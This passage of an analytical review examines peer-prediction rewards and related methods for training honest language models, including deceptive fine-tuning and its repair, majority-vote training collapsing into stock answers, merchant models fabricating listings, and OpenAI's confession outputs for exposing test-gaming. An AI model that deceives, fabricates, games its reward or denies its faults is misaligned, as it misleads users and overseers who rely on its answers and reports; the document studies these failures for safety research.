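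Feng and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond correlated agreement to any payment rule that depends on a fixed number of recent rounds. For each such rule, there are no-regret algorithms under which the agents never become honest. In the proof, both agents commit to reports unrelated to what they observe, chosen so that none of the four options would have done noticeably better on average.

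The positive result concerns a narrower family of algorithms. The agent keeps a running total of what each of the four options would have earned, and a fixed function of those totals gives the probability of choosing each one. The function must treat the options alike, give an option with a higher total at least as much probability as one with a lower total, and give the leading option a probability that approaches 1 as its lead grows. The family includes multiplicative weights, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its total, and follow the leader, in which the agent picks the option with the highest total.

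If both agents use algorithms from this family, they will with probability 1 end up both reporting honestly for good or both flipping for good, provided that the chance of choosing a trailing option shrinks quickly as the leading option's advantage grows. An exponential decline is fast enough. If the chance fell only in inverse proportion to that advantage, the agents would choose trailing options less and less often but might never stop. Feng and colleagues added this condition in a revision, after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the convergence claim they had published in 2022.

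The proof follows the same pattern as the gradient example. The totals for the two fixed answers always stay between −1 and 1, so neither can build up a lead. The totals for honesty and flipping always sum to zero, so one rises as the other falls. If Ann favours honesty while Ben favours flipping, both lose on average until one stops favouring its option. A lucky run can then give the same option a large lead in both agents' totals, after which each agent's choices reinforce the other's.

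Several limits stand between this theorem and a language model:

- It covers only two possible judgements, and whether any payment rule guarantees convergence with more is an open question.
- Each kind of agreement must be more common than each kind of disagreement. For Ann and Ben, that requires between 20% and 80% of proofs to be flawed. When 90% are valid, both report a flaw in 10% of proofs, while each kind of disagreement occurs in 16%. Honesty is still an equilibrium then, but the convergence theorem no longer applies.
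- The agents know what every option would have earned. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the answers that a model actually produced.
- The outcome can be flipping. If valid and flawed proofs are equally common, the two outcomes are equally likely from a neutral start, because the algorithms treat all the options alike and the payments have the same symmetry.

Starting with a mostly honest policy should improve the odds considerably, but that advantage comes from the earlier training and not from the payment.

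The paper's simulations add little support. Feng and colleagues ran each algorithm 400 times for 800 rounds, but an error in the code produced judgements that violate the theorem's assumption about agreement. They also counted a run as converged if both agents settled on the same option, even an uninformative one. They describe the results as illustrations, not as verification of the theorem.

### A convergence proof that starts near honesty

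Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, make a stronger claim for language models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, mark each answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator's reward depends on how its marks compare with the others'. The majority mark then serves as feedback for the generator.

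For each pair of discriminators, a program divides the questions into two halves and counts how often each combination of marks occurs in each half. It then calculates a determinant for each half:

(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (one kind of disagreement × the other kind)

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Suppose Ann and Ben each mark eight proofs honestly. Each half then has an expected determinant of 12 × (0.34² − 0.16²) = 1.08, where 12 is the number of ordered pairs of different proofs among four. Since the halves are independent, the expected payment is 1.08² ≈ 1.17. With the same measure of honesty as before, it is in general

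1.17 × (a_Ann)² × (a_Ben)²

With the squares, whether a reader such as Ann becomes more honest now depends on the sign of her own a, so a partner who flips can't pull her into flipping. But she earns as much by flipping alone as by being honest, because flipping makes both determinants negative and their product positive. Under the paper's lemma, honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever the others do), but the proof makes an exception for this kind of relabelling.

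Chen and colleagues update the discriminators by online mirror descent, which multiplies each probability by an exponential factor that depends on the slope of the reward. They prove that this method has no regret and that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the policies converge to the unique equilibrium, which they take to be the honest one.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, because Feng and colleagues show that no regret is not enough on its own, and Chen and colleagues add two assumptions. They confine the policies to a neighbourhood of an honest reference policy, and they assume that the reward is concave there (its graph bends downwards). A small neighbourhood of this kind excludes flipped and uninformative policies, so the proof concerns learners that are already close to honest. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to be honest, but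 a developer who could be sure they had such a model would already have solved much of the problem.

The concavity assumption also fails in the simplest case. For two readers like Ann and Ben, the payment grows with the square of Ann's a, so its graph bends upwards. Training still leads to honesty in this example if both start above zero, so the conclusion may hold for a different reason, but the paper's proof doesn't establish it.

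The experiments used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each as discriminators, and ran the game for 10 iterations on batches of eight questions. The table shows accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA contains very hard science questions.

| Benchmark | Majority vote before the game | Best single discriminator before the game | Best baseline method | Majority vote after the game |
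| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over the baseline methods are large, and the gains over the best single discriminator are smaller. On GPQA, even the improved score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The weaker discriminators improved most. One rose from 57.2% to 86.2% on ARC-Challenge, close to the level of the other two.

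The program adjusted each discriminator's probabilities for the marks on each question, but it did not train the models or change their weights. The weaker discriminators therefore improved by moving towards the others on those questions, and their gains would not carry over to new ones.

Adjusting each question separately also breaks another assumption of the lemma, that a discriminator uses the same strategy on every question. Without that assumption, discriminators can receive a much higher payment for agreeing than for being honest. If two discriminators both mark the first two answers in each half as correct and the last two as incorrect, each determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 and the payment is 16, compared with an average of 1.17 for Ann and Ben's honest marks. In the experiments, the discriminators mostly agreed on right answers, probably because at least one of them started out mostly right.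 The results are better evidence for a way of combining several models' judgements than for the claim that the payment makes models honest.

### Copies that change together

The equilibrium proof compares what a participant earns by being honest with what it could earn if it alone changed its strategy. If a developer trains one set of weights and uses copies of them for every participant, each update changes all the participants, so none can change alone.

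This matters most for strategies that are rewarded only when everyone adopts them, such as calling the longer half of the proofs flawed and the shorter half valid. The table shows the expected reward under correlated agreement when one reader uses this strategy and when all the copies do.

| Share of proofs judged by length | Ann changes alone | All copies change together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
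| 25% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

For Ann alone, honesty is better than any alternative, but for the copies it is only a local optimum, and another policy gets a higher reward. Training still corrects small drifts from honesty, because a copy that judges a few proofs by length is mostly paired with honest reports. But once the copies judge more than about 26% of proofs by length, further training strengthens the habit.

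Separate models that learn at the same time can also reach the higher-reward equilibrium, but each has to learn the behavior itself, whereas a single change to shared weights is enough for all the copies. Copies are also likely to respond to the same irrelevant features and make the same mistakes. Using participants from different model families, or holding most of them fixed while one trains, would come closer to the conditions of the proof.

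Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants in their training experiment. They used an offline form of DPO, with pairs of answers that they had scored beforehand, instead of updating all the copies against one another during training. The copies therefore couldn't develop a new habit together and earn rewards for it. But using fixed pairs also makes the experiment differ more from the theory, because the scores don't change when the policy does.

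### An expert that doesn't learn

The expert in that experiment kept its original weights. This is an advantage because, if Ann alone flipped her reports, an expert still in training would learn to reverse them, and she would lose nothing by flipping.

But a frozen expert removes the other half of Schoenebeck and Yu's guarantee, that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty. Their proof requires the expert to account for the strategies the participants use. Suppose Ann and Ben judge proofs, 90% of which are valid, and the expert's forecasts assume that both readers are honest. The expert initially gives Ben a 26% chance of saying "flawed", and raises this to 38% if Ann says it. If both are honest, they earn about 0.02 bits each. If both call every proof flawed, the expert underestimates their agreement every time, and they earn about 0.56 bits each.

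Honesty is still an equilibrium here, because Ann would lose about 0.05 bits on average if she called every proof flawed while Ben stayed honest. But the equilibrium is easily upset, because once Ben calls more than about 10% of proofs flawed without reading them, Ann's reward increases if she does the same more often. An expert that kept learning would soon predict "flawed" with near certainty, and the reward would fall to zero.

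A developer therefore has to choose between punishing a lone flipper and preventing a profitable collapse of the whole pool. Retraining the expert occasionally might be a workable compromise, because it would leave time for lone deviations to be punished. Qiu and colleagues' expert can also adapt a little without retraining, since its prompt includes both participants' answers to three earlier questions. If both had given the same stock answer each time, even a frozen expert might start to predict it.

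### Models that know about the payment

In the account so far, only the optimisation algorithm responds to rewards. Qiu and colleagues say that, under their theorem, the incentive also applies to models that reason, while answering, about how to maximise their scores. This requires much more of the model, which has to understand the scoring rule, predict what the others will report, work out which answer will score highest and have a high score as its goal.

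Recent work on language models as economic agents gives some reason for doubt. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate an online marketplace where models write product listings and compete for buyers. Under competitive pressure, merchants with a standing instruction to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80%, depending on the model. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. It lowers a merchant's reputation, and so its future sales, by

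c (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the merchant's reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5% in their simulation, spares honest merchants who receive only mistaken complaints. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. It is there because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled.

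A rational merchant would take this rule into account from the start. Yang and colleagues argue that a rule designed for such a merchant may not affect a language model, whose behaviour depends on its prompt. They report that explaining the rule in the prompt did not lead merchants to reason about correcting their behaviour. Merchants did so when a short note, added only after their reputation fell, told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. Fabrication then fell sharply in every model tested. Merchants whose reputation was safe whatever they wrote never received the note and kept fabricating.

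This is good evidence that stating an incentive isn't enough to make a model act on it, but weaker evidence that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. Yang and colleagues used a placebo with the same timing to rule out the possibility that merchants were only reacting to being asked to reflect. But the real note also contained a clue to the cause of the loss, so a merchant could take it as an instruction to be careful. A self-interested merchant should start fabricating again if the penalty becomes smaller than the profit from lying, while an obedient one should stay cautious for as long as the notes keep coming.

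In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims more generally that standard auctions rewarding honest bidding, including generalisations of the second-price auction, fail for language models whose valuations depend on the prompt. Whether they fail seems to depend on when the valuation changes. Suppose a model values a painting at $100 under one description and $80 under another. If it sees only one description throughout, its best bid is still its valuation under that description. But if it bids $100, wins at a price of $90 and then values the painting at $80, it has lost $10 by bidding honestly. The auction also fails if the wording of its rules changes the model's valuation.

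The same problem arises with honest answers. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is this proof valid?" and "Is there a mistake in this proof?", it has no single judgement for the reward to reveal.

Guo proposes using obviously strategy-proof rules, under which a participant can see that honesty is best without working out what others might do. In an auction with a rising price, for example, a bidder who values the painting at $100 can see at $90 that staying in can't hurt, because she can still leave at $100. Peer prediction can't be this simple, because Ann loses something by reporting honestly if Ben happens to disagree, and gains something by reporting dishonestly if he happens to match her report. Honesty is better only on average, so a model that chose its answers by reasoning about the payment would have to estimate those averages correctly.

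## What training on peer-based rewards has produced

Only a few experiments have trained a model on a peer-based reward. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe their method as training-free. In the most direct test, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive and then used their mutual-prediction scores to repair it.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which got 50.80% of the test questions right. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 model-written deceptive answers for 2,000, 5,000 or 7,000 steps. Longer training made it less accurate.

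The repair needed pairs of better and worse answers. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered each question, one of them with instructions to deceive. SmolLM-135M, an expert about one-sixtieth the size of the participants, scored the answers by mutual prediction. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave 120,000 pairs for DPO. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions. The table shows the accuracies from Qiu and colleagues' chart, which appear to come from the runs with this expert.

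| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | After 400 repair steps | After 1,600 | After 3,200 | After 6,400 | Share of the loss regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 43.75% | 47.75% | 47.91% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 38.41% | 43.49% | 44.08% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 34.35% | 41.15% | 43.12% | 43.23% | 54% |

The training recovered 50 to 60% of the lost accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues generously describe as most of it. More of the same training would probably not have helped, because accuracy hardly changed between 3,200 and 6,400 steps.

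They also built pairs from the grades of two LLM judges, SmolLM-135M and Mistral-7B. Models trained on either judge's pairs recovered less than the model trained on peer prediction, so an expert too weak to answer most of the questions ranked the answers more usefully than a judge about 50 times its size. The chart gives no accuracies for the judges, which makes the size of the advantage hard to assess.

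### What the ranked pairs taught

Three of the four copies answering each question were honest. Whenever the expert gave the deceiver the lowest score, the resulting pair ranked an honest answer above a deceptive one, and DPO trained the model away from the deception it had just learned. A developer who knew which copy had the deceptive instructions could have built such pairs without an expert. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny expert can pick out a lone deceiver often enough to guide training. In Qiu and colleagues' other tests, Mistral-7B as the expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones once half the pool was deceptive. Pairs from such a pool would have trained the model to deceive more.

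The judges' results also suggest that the pairs mainly carried information about who was lying. On ordinary answers, a 7B judge's grades had followed correctness more closely than a 135M expert's scores did. If the pairs had mostly taught the model which answers were correct, the 7B judge should have produced the better model. Qiu and colleagues remark that peer-prediction training doesn't seem to affect an ordinary Llama model much, which they take as a sign that the scores already suit such models. The reward therefore restored accuracy that a model had lost, but seems to have added little to a model that hadn't lost any.

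The deception was also unusually easy to undo. The same instructions probably produced both the 50,000 training answers and the deceiver's answers in the pairs. If so, the rejected answers were examples of exactly the behavior the model had to unlearn. A model that had learned to mislead people under RLHF might do it by leaving things out or by sounding sure, and the pool might contain no openly deceptive answer to compare with its own.

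Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than honesty. A repaired model that scores 43% might have lost some of its knowledge and be giving its best guess every time, or it might still be lying on some questions. Training on false answers can change what a model takes to be true as well as what it says. Ren and colleagues compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, which could separate these possibilities, but Qiu and colleagues report no such test. Their test questions were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the repair works on other kinds of questions.

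Qiu and colleagues' experiment applied little optimisation pressure, though they conclude that peer prediction is robust against it. They fixed the pairs in advance, so the model never received a score for a new answer of its own and couldn't discover by trial and error what a 135M expert overrates. A second expert, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave higher scores to models after peer-prediction training and lower ones after deceptive training, which is mildly reassuring. In their slides, they list training the source, target and expert together as future work.

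### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, let several models learn at once. Two of them, Shi Feng and Yiling Chen, had earlier proved the convergence theorem for learning agents. In their new method, PST, three models answer a question in turn, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the group's answer because its author has read all the others. Each earlier model then calculates how much its own answer helps it predict the group's answer:

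r = log P(group's answer | question, own answer) − log P(group's answer | question)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If the probabilities are accurate, its average over many answers is the mutual information. The pointwise quantity has the same form as the payment to a source. But in PST, one model is both source and expert, and the target has read the source's answer and may have copied it, so the proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't apply.

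PST uses r to set the size of each update. The model trains on its own answer with a weight of σ(−r/3), where σ is the logistic function. The weight is 0.50 if r is 0, meaning the answer didn't help predict the group's answer, 0.12 if r is 6, and 0.88 if r is −6. The last model trains on the group's answer at full weight. The order changes before each of the five passes through the questions.

Feng and colleagues say that models which stray from the group receive the largest corrections, but the printed formula doesn't obviously do this. It gives the most weight to answers that were least predictive of the group's answer, and training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely. If the weight is a plain multiplier, as their description suggests, PST most strongly reinforces the answers that stray from the group, which is the opposite of what a peer-prediction reward would do.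 In that case, any improvement may come from the rest of the procedure, in which models write answers after reading other models' attempts and then train on those answers.

Feng and colleagues tested PST on three sets of mathematics problems: systems of equations (SimulEq), harder problems with whole-number answers (MATH-500-Numeric), and arithmetic word problems (MultiArith). The table also shows a simpler method, majority-vote fine-tuning, which trains each model on a sampled response with the majority answer.

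| Benchmark | Model | Before | After majority-vote fine-tuning | After PST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimulEq | Gemma 2 2B | 13.17% | 13.99% | 15.27% |
| SimulEq | Llama 3.2 1B | 12.14% | 12.76% | 14.94% |
| SimulEq | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.44% | 20.16% | 25.52% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | Gemma 2 2B | 20.94% | 21.38% | 23.87% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | Llama 3.2 1B | 24.43% | 24.84% | 26.73% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.58% | 32.39% | 33.80% |
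| MultiArith | Gemma 2 2B | 56.62% | 56.55% | 57.48% |
| MultiArith | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.97% | 53.45% | 58.65% |
| MultiArith | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 85.76% | 86.90% | 90.21% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points per benchmark, and Feng and colleagues report similar gains for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some gains are too small to mean much alone, such as Gemma's 0.86 points on MultiArith, which is well within the 3.2-point standard deviation between runs. Feng and colleagues take PST's lead over majority-vote fine-tuning as evidence that the weighting helps. But PST also uses answers written in turn, which majority-vote fine-tuning lacks, and these could explain some of the lead. None of their comparisons keeps those answers while holding the weight constant.

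The paper also reports that after PST the best single model beat the original majority vote of all three. But that model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had already beaten the vote before PST (for example, 21.44% against 15.09% on SimulEq), because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

A larger limitation is that each model was trained on the questions it was later tested on, though without their answers. Feng and colleagues leave testing on held-out questions to future work. Conventional fine-tuning on 500 other problems helped less, but those models hadn't been trained on the test questions.

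Their theory doesn't fill the gap. It describes each model's ability s and the quality v of the group's signal, both between 0 and 1, by the equations

ds/dt = a(1 − s) × max(v − s, 0)  and  dv/dt = b(1 − v) × (the highest s)

Neither quantity can fall, so the equations rule out collapse by assumption. They also imply that, as long as any model has some ability, v keeps rising towards 1 and every model's accuracy rises towards 100%. In the experiments, the gains levelled off within five passes. Feng and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, but under the equations accuracy would level off only at 100%.

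The problems also gave the models no particular reason to misreport, so the gains say more about reasoning than about honesty.

### Labels that predict one another

Another approach applies mutual prediction to labels instead of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pile of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and look for the set of "true" and "false" labels that makes most sense to a pretrained model as a whole. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study of RLHF and misleading answers.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

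U = α × Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where α balances the two parts. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the others, which should happen if all the labels follow one concept that the model understands.

The search starts with about eight random labels. The program then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels.

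The first part of the score has the same weakness as a reward for agreement, because it doesn't subtract what the model could have predicted without the other labels. If there are 100 claims and sensible labels let the model predict each one with 80% confidence, the sum is about −22. If every claim has the same label and the model predicts each with 99% confidence, the sum rises to about −1. Wen and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on the count of contradictions to prevent it. For mathematics, their rule is that two different answers to one question can't both be true. This stops the program from labelling everything true. As stated, the rule would still allow it to label everything false, though the search seems to have avoided that in practice.

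Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for Llama 3 8B on mathematical solutions and for Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With the 8B model on TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse. On judgements of which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless, ICM beat training on labels from crowdworkers. It also reached about 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while human annotators reached 60%. The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues suspected an error, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the search again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on another model.

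The researchers then tested ICM on a commercial model. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant's scores matched those of one trained from human labels, but they were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how highly a second reward model rated the responses and are little evidence of honesty in particular.

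Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as better, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so a search for coherent answers couldn't find that preference. This is a practical version of Gao and colleagues' result that a designer can't use a payment based only on reports to specify which shared feature they care about.

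For honesty, the worry is that "true" and "what an educated person would accept as true" may both be natural concepts for the model. Each gives a coherent set of labels, and they differ only on questions where educated people are wrong. The success on TruthfulQA is encouraging because its questions invite popular errors, but people have already identified and corrected those errors, and the test has been public since 2021. It's much less clear which concept the search would settle on where nobody has yet noticed the mistake.

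*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It counts a set of answers as more coherent if the pretrained model could encode it in fewer bits. Preferring coherent answers is then like preferring simple explanations when data are scarce. A pretrained model is the best available measure of simplicity because it approximates the process that generated its training text, so coherence should be a poorer guide where that text is misleading.

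### Training on a model's own majority answer

ICM searches for its labels while the model stays fixed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) recalculated the reward from the model's answers as the model changed. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A program gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached the most common final answer and 0 to the others.

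This worked surprisingly well at first. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or from old AIME competitions, peak accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model got 75% of the way to the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually produced.

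On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then dropped sharply while the reward rose steeply. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's output, they found essentially random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem.

The early gains could come from the model settling on the answers it already gives most often. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 60% of the time, and on a fourth it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. Rewarding the majority answer to each question makes that answer more common, until the model gives it every time. Accuracy rises to 75%, although the model now never gets the fourth question right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general version,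 in which the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

Up to this point, the reward arguably makes the model more honest, because the model stops giving varied answers and settles on the one it considers most likely. On the fourth question, that answer is honest but false. The stock answer the model gives later is a different kind of failure.

Other experiments have found the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports it for three Qwen models of different sizes trained on MATH. The clearest example comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), in which Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, it had learned to answer 0. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived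 the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

### Whether the collapse is an uninformative equilibrium

The science model behaved much like a participant in an uninformative equilibrium. It reported 0 even though its reasoning contained the right answer, 68.4 grams. An attempt that answered 68.4 grams while all the others answered 0 would have earned nothing. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained seems to have gone further. Its text no longer contained a solution to report, so it resembles Ann when she calls every proof valid without reading any.

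The reward is also highest there, as it always has been with simple payments for agreement. Shafayat and colleagues likewise note that giving an identical response to every problem is an optimal policy for their model. Such a policy is also hard to train away, because once every attempt earns a reward of 1, no attempt scores above average and training has nothing to reinforce.

It is less obvious how a model gets there. While its other attempts are serious, a single stock answer gets no reward, so small deviations shouldn't be reinforced. The collapse may start on hard problems, because the reward goes to the most common answer even if fewer than half the attempts give it. If 95% of serious attempts agree on an answer, a stock answer has to make up nearly 49% of all attempts to become the most common. If serious attempts are so scattered that no answer appears in more than 10% of them, a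 stock answer needs just over 9%. After that, each update makes the stock answer more common, and because all the attempts come from the same weights, the habit can spread to easier problems. This would explain why the collapse came sooner on DAPO than on MATH, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Game theory therefore describes the end state better than it describes how training got there. Economists worry that separate participants will coordinate on an uninformative answer. Here, a single policy drifted into giving one without coordination, which can happen because copies of the same policy change together.

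Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect the peak. This works, but it means some checkable questions are needed again. *Co-rewarding* instead uses rephrased versions of each question and reports stable training. But if its reward still depends only on agreement, a model that answers 0 to every version would get the full reward, so rephrasing probably makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

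Correlated agreement would remove the incentive, since a model that always answers 0 would earn nothing. If a model gave its most common answer to each problem 60% of the time and spread the rest over many other answers, two attempts would match about 36% of the time on the same problem and hardly ever on different ones, so it would earn about 0.36. But a model could still earn a high reward by using irrelevant features of the question. If it always answered with the last number printed in the question, it would agree with itself perfectly and rarely give the same answer to two different problems, so it would earn almost 1 without solving anything.

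Mutual-prediction scores should resist a stock answer too, if the expert learns to expect it. Existing experiments can't confirm this. Qiu and colleagues' training did not collapse, but it used fixed pairs. PST generated new answers as its models changed, but only for five passes with small updates. A direct test would train one model on majority-vote rewards until it collapses, then train the same model for as long on mutual-prediction scores that are recalculated at every step.

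Such a test would also need a control group trained on meaningless rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers, notes that earlier studies traced some gains in this field to spurious rewards or to test questions that had leaked into the training data. According to the paper, researchers have not yet settled when training without correct answers works.

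## Rewarding admissions separately from answers

The science model that learned to answer 0 had already worked out the right amount of sucrose, so a developer could have asked it afterwards whether its answer was sound. Whether a model then admits a fault depends on how training has rewarded admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Manas Joglekar and colleagues developed there. The model produces a second output, called a confession, that reports how it fell short in its first, and training rewards the confession only for accuracy.

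### What an admission costs

Suppose a model has to write a program, which a grader judges by running tests. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a program that merely tricks the tests has a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. Now suppose the developer also asks the model whether the program does what the user wanted, and gives one reward for the program and the report together. If the model admits the trick, the grader can check for it and gives no reward. If the model denies the trick, it keeps its 50% chance of passing. Training therefore teaches the model to deny the trick as well as to use it.

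With separate rewards, the confession does not change the program's reward, but earns a second reward for accuracy. Let *a* be the probability that the grader accepts an honest admission and *d* the probability that it accepts a false denial. The table shows the expected rewards when *a* is 0.90. The grader rejects half of all false denials in the third column (*d* = 0.50) and 1% of them in the last (*d* = 0.99).

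| What the model does | One reward for both | Separate rewards, fault often visible | Separate rewards, fault almost invisible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricks the tests and admits it | 0 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 |
| Tricks the tests and denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.99 = 1.49 |

Once the rewards are separate, the program earns 0.50 in both rows, so that reward no longer affects the choice. Admitting the trick earns a higher reward whenever *a* is greater than *d*. The grader can therefore be quite easy to fool, as long as it accepts honest admissions more often than false denials. When it can't detect the fault, it rewards a convincing denial.

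The confession's reward also mustn't affect how the model chooses its answer. Otherwise the model could earn reward by making an obvious mistake on purpose and then describing it perfectly, much as Damani and colleagues' model gave worthless answers with zero confidence. OpenAI applies the confession reward only to the confession's text, similar to how Bani-Harouni and colleagues treated the answer as fixed when they rewarded confidence.

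The confession reward therefore gives the model no incentive to stop cheating. In the example, its expected reward is still 0.50 for tricking the tests and 0.10 for trying honestly. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

### Confessions from GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its strongest models, to confess when a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) asks for a report on the last answer. The report has three parts:

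- a list of the instructions, constraints and aims that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. It doesn't receive a label for whether the answer complied. Barak and colleagues see this as a major advantage, because a developer can then add confessions to any reinforcement learning task instead of building special tests with known faults.

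In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, the model says it met the requirement about the letter's subject but not the one about sentence length, and it mentions the misleading numbers.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke scheming, cheating on tests, disobeying instructions and hallucinating. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so it doesn't show what share of its faults the model concealed or missed. The model would have confessed to about 91% of its faults if it misbehaved half the time, but only 56% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions'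 Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some of the tests of cheating, the model admitted nearly 90% of its violations.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. A judge sorted each confession by how it treated the specific misbehaviour the test was meant to provoke. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training it rarely accused itself falsely. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed a requirement because of the misbehaviour. The biggest change was from saying it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred to admitting this failure.

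This is a useful improvement, but it isn't clearly an improvement in honesty. A model that says it is unsure may be hedging to protect itself or may not have checked its work carefully. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. A better test of honesty would be to train a model that lies in its confessions and check whether it stops.

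### Effects on the main answer

The two rewards are separate, but the same weights produce both outputs, so a change that improves confessions could also make answers better or worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory lower performance on the main task. Its own method puts an honest persona in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model answers, so training the persona can't affect the answer.

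Greater separation may also have drawbacks. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that training models to have an alternate honest personality worked less well than simpler prompting and fine-tuning. Barak and colleagues also see an advantage in using the same weights for the answer and the confession, because a confessing model can draw on the internal activations that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps. Comparing a model's reports on its own answers with its reports on another model's could help measure it.

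### Whether admitting is easier than inventing a cover story

If a model can learn to fool the grader of its answers, it might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. OpenAI replies that admitting a fault and showing the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader. Barak and colleagues add that a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for everything that might be wrong. They expect the worst deliberate faults to be the easiest to confess convincingly.

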